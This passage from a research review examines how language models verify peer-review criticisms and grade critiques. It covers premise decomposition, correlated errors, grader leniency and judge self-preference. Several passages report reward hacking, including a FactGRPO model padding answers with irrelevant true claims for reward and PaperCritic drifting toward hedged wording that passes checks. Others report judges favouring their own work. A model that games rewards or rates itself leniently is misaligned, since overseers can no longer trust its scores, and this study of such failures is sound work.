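| Questions | 0.55 | 0.48–0.58 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Arguments | 0.46 | 0.30–0.48 | 0.11–0.40 |
| Bare assertions | 0.39 | 0.00–0.24 | 0.02–0.18 |
| All | 0.49 | 0.38–0.48 | 0.26–0.38 |

F1 here measures how well a model finds the misinformed points, and most models scored between 0.4 and 0.5 overall. Flagging every point would give an F1 of about 0.30. GPT-5, the best by this measure, caught 57% of the misinformed points, but 58% of its flags were wrong. The models did worst on the type of point that people disagreed about most.

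Some of the models' errors were pedantic. One premise was that a method used the prompt "let's do this step by step". All three annotators gave it full marks, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave it 2 out of 5 because the actual wording was "Let's think step by step". Giving this model access to the authors' reply raised its F1 on arguments from 0.40 to 0.49 but lowered it on bare assertions.

Scoring premises appeared to work far better than scoring whole arguments. GPT-5's F1 was 0.22 when it rated each argument as a whole, and 0.48 when it rated the premises and failed any argument with a false one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.47.

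Part of this gain arises because the human labels changed too, and a larger share of arguments now count as misinformed. Excluding borderline scores, *PremiseCheck* counts 16 misinformed arguments out of 296 by people's whole-argument ratings, but 46 out of 216 by their premise ratings. A model that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.10 on the first set and 0.35 on the second. Its kappa would be 0 on both, though, whereas GPT-5's kappa rose from 0.18 to 0.35, so scoring premises probably does help.

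### Checking 9,267 review comments

*PremiseCheck* introduces a checking system and a benchmark, ReviewFact, which combines labels from ReviewCritique, ReviewScore and the study by Kim and colleagues. A comment counts as an error if it makes a claim about the reviewed paper that the paper doesn't support. Mistakes of judgment, such as exaggerating a minor concern, don't count.

GPT-5.5 rewrites a comment as one to six premises without seeing the paper. Jev, the verifier that doesn't generate text, classifies each premise as being about the paper or about general knowledge. It then reads the paper and estimates the probability that the premise is true. The comment's score is the lowest of these probabilities, on the reasoning that one false premise makes the comment wrong.

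The paper reports AUROC, the percentage of pairs of one erroneous and one correct comment in which the system gives the erroneous comment the lower score. Chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100.

| Reviews | Comments | Errors | Premises checked by Jev | GPT-5.5 on the whole comment | Jev on the whole comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 6,466 | 308 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 49.9 |
| Machine learning | 216 | 46 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 61.2 |
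| Natural sciences | 2,585 | 65 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 58.7 |

Splitting lets a cheap verifier match GPT-5.5 at about half the cost, but neither is accurate. Among the 5% of NLP comments that the system ranked as most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random sample. Since 4.8% of all the comments are errors, only about 10% to 14% of these suspicious comments were errors.

Jev does much better on single premises than on whole criticisms. On 452 premises about papers, 33 of them false, its AUROC was 83.8, compared with 81.2 for GPT-5.5. A model wrote these premises and people rated them for ReviewScore, although *PremiseCheck* calls them "human-reconstructed". They come only from reconstructions that people had judged faithful, so 84 is roughly what the verifier can do after a good decomposition. Jev, GPT-5.5 and a smaller GPT model scored between 54 and 60 when they judged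 whether whole criticisms were correct, using the labels from Kim and colleagues. Those labels include mistakes of judgment, so poor decomposition isn't the only reason for the gap.

On the NLP reviews, GPT-5.5 was no better a verifier than Jev when given the same premises (AUROC 62.7 against 63.0). MiniCheck-7B, a small fact-checking model, lowered AUROC to 54.0 because it rejected too many correct premises. Excluding premises that allege an omission, MiniCheck scored 25.5% of premises below 0.3, compared with 11.2% for Jev. Each comment takes the score of its lowest-scoring premise, so one wrongly rejected premise can lower the score of the whole comment. Comments average 3.3 premises each. If rejections, meaning scores below 0.3, were independent and equally common for all premises, MiniCheck would reject at least one premise in 62% of comments, and Jev in 32%.

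Changing the decomposer mattered less, as long as the model used was reasonably capable. Six of the seven models tested scored between 61 and 65, while Gemma 3 27B scored 57.5.

The wording of the verifier's question mattered more than most of these swaps. Eight versions of "does the paper contradict this?" gave an AUROC of 67.6, while eight versions of "does the paper support this?" gave 63.0. Asking about support lowers the score of any premise that the paper doesn't mention, which again treats unsettled claims as false.

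Splitting a comment into premises works only if one false premise makes the whole comment wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 81.5 against people's ratings of whole machine-learning arguments when it judged the whole comment, and the premise system scored 59.9. That test had only 16 errors, but the natural-science reviews show a smaller gap in the same direction once mistakes of judgment count as errors.

### Which step causes the failures

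Three annotators examined 164 of the system's failures and identified the earliest step that explained each one. A false alarm was a correct comment in the lowest-scoring tenth, and a miss was an error that scored above the median.

| Cause | NLP false alarms | NLP misses | Machine-learning false alarms | Machine-learning misses | Natural-science false alarms | Natural-science misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
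| Splitting | 29 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Choosing paper or general knowledge | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Checking | 7 | 18 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Combining scores | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubtful expert label | 5 | 20 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 14 |

Splitting caused 58% of the false alarms on NLP reviews, while checking caused 45% of those on natural-science reviews. These shares are approximate because the annotators agreed only moderately on the cause (Fleiss' kappa of 0.45), and because blaming the earliest faulty step counts the error against the decomposer even when the verifier also made a mistake. Adding the columns doesn't give overall shares either, because the annotators examined 50 false alarms and 50 misses, while the NLP reviews contain several times as many false alarms as misses.

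False alarms and misses came from different splitting errors. Of the 40 false alarms that splitting caused, 21 came from a claim the reviewer hadn't made, 12 from a premise that referred to the wrong thing and 7 from a vague quantity word. In all 19 misses, the decomposer had left out or weakened the false claim. This difference follows from using the lowest premise score, since an extra premise can only lower the result and a missing one can only raise it.

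In one false alarm, a comment mentioned evidence from a "paper", probably not the one it was criticising. The decomposer wrote "the paper", which made two premises false, and Jev gave each a probability of 0.03.

Checking caused 20 false alarms, 10 of them because the evidence was outside the text given to Jev. In 18 of the 27 misses, Jev gave the wrong answer on a clear and faithful premise. Jev can also misjudge claims about where something appears in a paper. One reviewer complained that Section 1 didn't cite CLIP, an image-and-text model, and the authors agreed and added the citation. Jev gave the complaint a probability of 0.04, probably because the paper cites CLIP in Section 4.

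The annotators doubted the expert's label rather than the system in 40% of the NLP misses. GPT-5.5, judging whole comments, also disagreed with the label in 12 of those 20 cases. The share of doubtful labels among all errors is probably lower, because bad labels tend to be more common among misses. If between a third and a half of the 308 errors scored above the median, roughly 40 to 60 errors (13% to 20% of the total) have doubtful labels.

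Doubtful labels can explain only part of the low AUROC. If a fifth of the comments labelled as errors were actually correct, and the system scored them like other correct comments, its AUROC on the real errors would be about 66 instead of 63.

### What 45 scientists found

For the study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. People had divided the human reviews by hand, mostly at bullet points and paragraph breaks, and the AI reviewers wrote up to five separate criticisms per paper. No decomposer was involved, and one criticism can contain several claims. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether its evidence was sufficient. These are averages per paper:

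| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the scientists could see which reviews were AI-written and the AI reviewers had instructions to raise only significant issues. The scientist who judged the criticisms of each paper also chose its best and worst human reviewers afterwards, which probably widens the gap between those two rows.

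After the correction described earlier, two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs of criticisms, compared with 3% for two humans. One AI reviewer covered about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and another human covered about 26%, so low recall against a single human reference is normal even for a good reviewer.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched no human reviewer's criticism, but the scientists judged 82% of these correct. A scoring method that treats unmatched criticisms as errors, as *EnGRICH* does, would penalize an AI reviewer for correct criticisms that the human reviewers didn't raise.

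### Automating the experts' judgments

Kim and colleagues used these labels to build PeerReview Bench, which scores new AI reviewers on 78 of the papers. The reference critique for each paper contains all the human criticisms that experts had judged correct, significant and well supported, usually about eight. Recall is the share of these that the AI reviewer also raises, according to the GPT-5.4 similarity judge. Precision is the share of the AI reviewer's criticisms that a model grader finds to meet all three criteria. The grader can open the paper, its figures and its code.

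The language-model graders appear to be about as good as an expert. Two scientists judged 908 criticisms, and the second agreed with the first about correctness 85.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first 87.9% of the time, GPT-5.4 82.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 81.5%. On significance and evidence, all three models' rates of agreement with the first scientist were within six percentage points of the second scientist's.

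About 89% of the scientists' labels were "correct", so a grader that accepted everything would agree with them about that often, which is more than any of the three models did.

The rare incorrect criticisms are a better test. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists had rejected, a specificity of 64% (95% interval about 48% to 78%). It rejected 41 of the 743 that both had accepted. These counts are approximate, because they add up to 54 errors, while the published agreement rates imply closer to 97.

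A simulation in the same paper can be used to check precision itself, which depends on all three judgments. GPT-5.4 filtered the reviews of 53 papers, keeping only the criticisms it judged to pass every test. Three AI reviewers wrote 12.7 criticisms per paper, of which the scientists passed 7.5. GPT-5.4 kept 5.9 of those 7.5, but also 3.5 of the 5.2 that the scientists had failed. Its sensitivity was 0.79 and its specificity 0.33, so Youden's J was only about 0.11. For human reviews, J was about 0.22.

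The benchmark's precision scores are accordingly much higher than the scientists' own figures:

| AI reviewer | Scientists | PeerReview Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The two columns may not cover exactly the same reviews, and the benchmark leaves out four papers, but that can hardly explain a 29-point difference. The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gap between the first and the last grows from 10 points to 36. A grader with the same error rates on every model can only shrink a gap, so this one must be more lenient with some models' criticisms than with others'.

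The grader's general leniency is probably due partly to different instructions. The scientists had to reject a criticism at the slightest doubt, whereas the grader is prompted to accept one if its main concern is valid, even if a supporting detail is wrong. It is also prompted to treat missing statistics or undefined figure labels as typically significant.

Kim and colleagues also report that GPT-5.4 is stricter with human criticisms than with AI ones. The correctness errors they cite are weak evidence for this. GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 29 of about 470 human criticisms (6%) and 12 of about 273 AI ones (4%), a difference that could easily be chance. The filtering simulation is stronger evidence, because GPT-5.4 kept 67% of the AI criticisms that the scientists had failed but only 36% of the human ones. Confident technical language may be one reason. One criticism it wrongly accepted cited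 a real mathematical problem that the paper's method had already dealt with.

Most of GPT-5.4's wrong rejections came from treating a partial answer as a complete one. For example, one reviewer wanted sample sizes reported in a consistent place. GPT-5.4 rejected the criticism because the paper usually reported them, although the complaint was about consistency. Splitting the criticism into claims first might have prevented this, as Kim and colleagues suggest.

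The recall scores have a simpler bias. The formula counts the similarity judge's matches without correcting for false ones, which build up as a reviewer writes more criticisms. When GPT-5.4 could raise up to 15 criticisms instead of 5, it wrote about twice as many and its recall rose from 27% to 42%. Much of that rise is probably real, but some of it may come from false matches.

### Why agreement is lower than on biographies

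VeriScore's verifier reached a kappa of 0.65 on biographies and general questions, well above the 0.3 to 0.4 that most models reached on ReviewScore. The two figures are based on different scales and label sets, but peer reviews are also harder to judge in several ways that help explain the difference.

Much of a review is implicit. For example, a question may presuppose that something is missing from the paper. In *PremiseCheck*, the decomposer has to state these implied claims without reading the paper. Asking it for unstated premises encourages it to invent claims, which cause many of the false alarms, but leaving those premises out would let false assumptions go unchecked.

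Of the 308 errors in the NLP reviews, 145 were complaints that a paper lacked something it contained. The verifier can't reject complaints about omissions by default, because an alleged omission was also the weakest premise in 36% of the correct comments. AI reviewers also report omissions that aren't real. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper's methods include an equation and several lines on the correction. GPT-5.4, acting as grader, accepted the criticism.

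The supposedly missing material may be in a figure or a supplement, and the models in ReviewScore saw neither figures nor appendices. In the failure analysis, the evidence was outside the paper's text in 18 of the 47 checking failures. None of the failures came from truncating long papers to fit the length limit.

When errors are rare, even a good verifier's warnings are unreliable. A verifier might catch 90% of false claims and wrongly flag 10% of true ones. In ChatGPT's biographies, where 42% of the claims were unsupported, 87% of the verifier's flags would be right. In the NLP reviews, where 4.8% of comments are errors, only 31% of its flags would be right. Rarity doesn't lower AUROC, which compares one error with one correct comment at a time, but it makes the estimate imprecise. The natural-science reviews contain 65 errors, so the difference in AUROC between the premise system and GPT-5.5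 could be anywhere from 9 points in GPT-5.5's favour to 8 points against it.

Disagreements about value judgments are the hardest to resolve with better evidence or better splitting. In ReviewScore, 36% of the disagreements between people and models over bare assertions arose because the assertion was a matter of values or gave no reasons. When one reviewer called a paper's findings "somewhat trivial", the annotators mostly agreed, but two Claude models listed the paper's contributions and disagreed. In Kim and colleagues' study, two scientists gave the same rating for significance only 60% of the time. Pairs of model graders agreed 85% to 89% of the time, so a second model would mostly repeat the first one's judgment, but each model matched the scientists only 54% to 65% of the time.

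Some of these judgments depend on customs that papers don't explain. GPT-5.2 generated a criticism that a particle-physics paper didn't include enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who judged the criticism agreed that the details were missing, but called the criticism irrelevant because CERN keeps such material internal and doesn't expect authors to share it.

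## When models grade model critiques: shared errors and outside checks

Model graders of peer reviews agreed with each other far more often than with scientists, so a second model's approval may add little evidence. The same problem can affect every step of scoring a critique, because a model can do all of them:

| Step | Effect if the model shares the critic's misconceptions | Human check that could reveal it |
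|---|---|---|
| Writing the reference answer or critique | Faults that both overlook don't lower recall | Look for faults the reference misses |
| Splitting texts into claims | A false assumption goes unstated | Compare the claims with the text |
| Checking the claims | False claims pass | Label the claims from evidence |
| Turning experts' notes into labels | The labels repeat the model's reading | Reread the notes |
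| Judging the decomposition | Omissions pass as complete | Rate the same decompositions |

When people label extracted claims, they test only the checking step, because they take the claims and the reference as given. MetaCritique's annotators, for example, were given GPT-4's claims and reference. GPT-5.5 interpreted experts' notes for part of ReviewFact, and an audit of claim labels can't test that step either.

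### How shared misconceptions change precision

Suppose a set of critiques contains 100 claims, 72 of them true. If the verifier's errors are unrelated to the critic's, it correctly labels 88% of the true claims and 88% of the false ones. Now suppose the verifier shares some of the critic's misconceptions, and so also accepts half of the false claims it would have caught.

| Verifier's errors | True claims accepted (of 72) | False claims accepted (of 28) | Measured precision |
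|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the critic's | 63.4 | 3.4 | 0.67 |
| Partly shared with the critic | 63.4 | 15.7 | 0.79 |

When the verifier's errors are independent of the critic's, the critic's measured precision is 5 points too low. When the two models share errors, it is 7 points too high, at 0.79 instead of 0.72. The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects for the verifier's error rates, but it makes the inflated estimate worse if those rates were measured on other critics' claims. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.88, it raises 0.79 to 0.88. The verifier's specificity on this critic's claims is only 0.44, and using that figure with the same sensitivity gives the correct 0.72.

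Whether "half" is realistic depends on how closely the two models' errors match. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false statement. If they separately accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false statements, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

share both accept = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

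Dividing by p₁ gives the share of the first model's errors that the second also accepts. Suppose the critic would accept 10% of false statements and the verifier 12%, and that the false claims in the critiques are typical of the ones the critic accepts. The example then becomes:

| Correlation between errors | Critic's false claims the verifier accepts | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.67 |
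| 0.25 | 36% | 0.74 |
| 0.45 | 56% | 0.79 |
| 0.56 | 67% | 0.82 |

At a correlation of 0.25, the score is close to the true 0.72 only because the verifier's false rejections offset most of the shared errors.

### How closely models' errors match

Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.25 between the text verdicts of open models. They tested 15 models, from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. For some pairs, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, even after the researchers adjusted for a tendency to say yes.

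Choosing a verifier from another model family did little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims. In tests with classifiers that read the models' internal activations, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but mixed pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%). The models' separate error rates account for about half of these joint errors, so a more accurate verifier may help more than a less similar one.

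Errors may match even more closely among the best models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges that choose the better of two answers. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the design-effect formula, the three judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge.

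Wrong reference labels may explain some of this, since judges that answer correctly on a mislabelled pair are all marked wrong. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges otherwise made independent errors on 5% of pairs, the correlation would still be about 0.33.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

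Using a different kind of verifier may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, the verifier that doesn't generate text, and the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The paper suggests literal reading, similar training and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but couldn't separate them.

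### Self-preference and deserved preference

A model that rates its own output highly may be right, so researchers have to separate bias from quality. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* by comparing the ranks that different judges gave the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, then each ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight judges showed this preference.

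Answer quality can't explain the difference, because the answer is the same. But the measure compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show that the judge is wrong. A model that gives more weight to completeness, for example, may both write fuller answers and rank them higher.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a text avoided commas or a piece of code passed a test. They used computer programs to determine the correct answers. They then compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

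On the writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges were more lenient with their own failures, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On code, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as other models' failures. This might be because its failures are harder to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups. In the fourth and easiest group, it passed none of its own failures. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly overall, so a judge can be highly accurate and still be strongly biased toward its own work.

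Much of the evidence for self-preference looks weaker with a better control. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated experiments from four earlier papers in which judges had preferred their own inferior answers. They replaced each of those answers with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Judges often preferred the replacement too, which accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference. About half the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained. Gemma 2 9B, for example, still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points on one dataset.

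*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also found that much of stronger models' self-preference was deserved. Harmful self-preference was most common on tasks the judge itself had got wrong. When a model checks its own critiques, its false claims are likely to fall in that category. The paper reports that longer reasoning before the verdict reduces this bias. However, Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of that with their control, and Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction on the writing instructions.

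Splitting a critique into claims might reduce self-preference by removing the critic's style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the sets had no author labels and returned when the researchers added labels, even false ones. Short extracted claims also carry little style, so hiding the critic's name and checking claims separately may help. This won't remove a misconception that the critic and the grader share, because the misconception is in the claim itself.

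### Why a model-written reference favours similar critics

Suppose an answer has ten real faults and a model-written reference critique lists six of them. Critic A, built on a similar model, finds five of the six and nothing else. Critic B finds three of the six, plus all four that the reference missed. B has found seven faults and A five, but recall against the reference is 5/6 (0.83) for A and 3/6 (0.50) for B. Recall therefore wrongly ranks A above B, even if the verifier labels every claim correctly. The example is plausible because AI reviewers repeat each other's points much more than human reviewers do.

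Errors in a reference answer can also favour similar models. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

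The training data for *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) may have this problem. *PaperCritic* trains a model to review machine-learning papers. Its data contain 23,215 criticisms of 989 papers, about 62% from human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 selected as references the criticisms it judged to have correct premises and a serious enough concern. GPT-5.2 had written 72.8% of those selected. These figures imply that GPT-5.4 selected about 52% of GPT-5.2's criticisms and 12% of the human ones.

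GPT-5.2 may have written better criticisms, or GPT-5.4 may have overrated criticisms from a closely related model. In the human audit, three experts labelled 226 criticisms from seven papers. Their final quality labels had an average correlation of 0.624 with GPT-5.4's and 0.597 with each other's. These figures combine criticisms by people and by GPT-5.2, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4 rated one group too highly. Comparing its errors on the two groups would help show whether it did.

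### What happens when the score becomes a reward

Training a model on a score can turn a small flaw in the score into a habit, because the model learns whatever raises its reward. FactGRPO, one of the methods tested in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, mainly rewards supported claims:

main reward = supported claims / (1 + all claims)

When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type. This response received a factuality reward of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. A critic could earn a high reward the same way, by padding its critique with true but trivial remarks.

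About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. The share was between 36% and 46% for all the methods that produced long answers, so this doesn't show that the reward caused them. The FactGRPO run also used only 11% of the published number of training steps. The experiment found a loophole in the reward, but no clear evidence that training had taught the model to use it.

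*PaperCritic* uses F1 as the reward, which closes the most obvious loopholes. Smaller models estimate precision by checking whether each criticism is correct and important, and estimate recall by matching criticisms to the references. Training raised a four-billion-parameter model's F1 from 11.2 to 45.1 out of 100, compared with 39.3 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 39.1 for Claude Opus 5. When the researchers left recall out of the reward, precision rose to 65.0 but recall fell to 10.3. Without the check for correct premises, recall was 53.0 and precision was 13.1.

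Reinforcement learning also narrowed the model's style. Afterward, 72% of its criticisms contained "can you", up from none, and 42% contained "but it is unclear that", up from 0.3%. Criticisms with "can you" passed the correctness check 15.5 percentage points more often than the others.

A question or an expression of doubt asserts less than a direct accusation, so it has fewer premises that can be false. Asking for missing evidence can still be good criticism, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better reviewing and how much from safer wording.

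Two further checks support the gain, but neither is conclusive. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced GPT-5.4 as the grader, PaperCritic's lead was larger (44.4, against 33.3 for DeepSeek and 33.1 for Opus 5), but the references were the same. Seven experts also compared PaperCritic's review with DeepSeek's, each on a different paper, and five preferred PaperCritic's. With so few comparisons, the true preference rate could be anywhere from 29% to 96%.

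*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses critique F1 to train judges that compare two answers. A judge can pick the better answer for a bad reason, and the paper estimates that 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques. Its reward therefore adds a bonus when the choice is correct and the critique's F1 against a human critique is above 0.5. Two models trained this way chose the better answer more often than models rewarded only for the choice. The paper avoids using recall alone because it tends to lead to reward hacking, since a judge could raise recall by listing as many complaints as possible.

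### The case for model grading

Checking a criticism can be much easier than thinking of it. A critic who says a study lacks a control experiment has to work out which experiment is needed, but a verifier only has to look for it in the paper. Experts are slow and often disagree, while a model can check thousands of claims. If people measure the model's error rates, they can correct the total.

The evidence supports the first part of this argument best when the verifier has something reliable to compare the critique with. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested graders on 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled as correct or not:

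| Grader | Correct on its own | Correct with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

The right-hand column uses F1 for the main points of the two critiques. The sample is small, but the differences are large. These models evidently found it easier to compare two critiques than to judge one without help, so the evaluation still relied partly on the people who wrote the human critiques.

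Statistical correction is still possible when models share errors, but people have to label claims from every critic being compared. Shared misconceptions also make the verifier's labels less useful. In the invented example, they lower the squared correlation between the verifier's labels and the human labels from 0.52 to 0.12, which is below Arawjo's threshold of 0.2 for a judge worth using.

With 1,000 claims and 100 human labels, the independent verifier adds as much information as 89 more human labels, while the one with shared errors adds only as much as about 13. Finding out which kind of verifier one has requires human labels on some of the critic's own claims. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend a small trusted set for finding shared errors, and Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge separately.

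### Planted errors

When researchers plant an error, they know where it is without asking a model to find it. OpenAI did this in two early projects on critiques. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries, and model critiques helped other people find the flaws. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to review code, partly on programs in which people had inserted bugs. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but the models also reported bugs that didn't exist.

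*PaperCritic* includes two newer tests of this kind. One uses CLAUSE-Legal, a set of contracts with planted legal conflicts. In a sample of 100 contracts with 298 conflicts, training raised the share the model found from 15% to 37%. GPT-5.4 compared the model's criticisms with descriptions of the planted conflicts, so it didn't have to find the conflicts itself.

The StoryFeedback test is less independent. After training, the model addressed the biggest problem in 90% of 100 damaged stories, up from 78%. But the grader, GPT-5.4, saw only the damaged story and the feedback, so these figures depend on its own judgment of what the biggest problem was.

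Planted errors are better for measuring recall than precision. On CLAUSE-Legal, precision was only about 15% after training, but a criticism counted as wrong if it didn't match a planted conflict. Some of those criticisms may have been about real problems in the contracts.

Tests with planted false claims can also miss errors that the critic and verifier share. A person who plants a false claim knows it is false, but a verifier similar to the critic may find the critic's own false claims plausible. The verifier in the invented example could reject 88% of planted false claims and still reject only 44% of the critic's. A fairer test would plant claims that people had already shown to be false, taken from other critiques by the same critic model.

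### Human critiques, author replies and formal checks

When humans write the references, a model can't gain an advantage by resembling the model that wrote them. On 50 papers from PeerReview Bench, which uses human criticisms as references, training raised PaperCritic's recall from 30% to 50%. On a code-review benchmark with 598 human comments, recall rose from 9% to 17%. This is good evidence that the model learned more than GPT-5.2's habits, although GPT-5.4 still matched its criticisms to the references. Some of the gain may come from longer reviews, which give a matcher more text to match. On machine-learning papers, the trained model's reviews were about 50% longer than the untrained model's.

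Human references are incomplete too. On the code benchmark, precision was only 8% after training, but a plausible problem counted as an error if no human reviewer had mentioned it.

Authors know their own papers, so their replies can reveal misreadings that outsiders would miss. But authors also want their papers accepted, so they may concede a weak criticism to please a reviewer or dispute a valid one. *PaperCritic* rejects replies as training labels because they are noisy, and in ReviewScore, replies had mixed effects on one model's judgments. Existing replies cover only the criticisms authors received, so new AI critiques need new replies.

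Programs and formal proofs can settle some claims without relying on a model's opinion. If a critic says that a function fails on an empty list, someone can run it on one. If a critic says that a theorem is false, a proof checker can verify a formal counterexample. Someone still has to translate the criticism into a test or a formal statement, and a model that misreads the criticism may test the wrong thing. Many criticisms, such as "this fault is serious", have no formal version.

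Gorbett and colleagues propose a contradiction check that needs no human labels. Two models each judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. For critiques, the pair could be "the answer gives the wrong year" and "the answer gives the right year".

The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. In tests on text verdicts, adjusted for the tendency to say yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, so two models can pass the check and still share many misconceptions.
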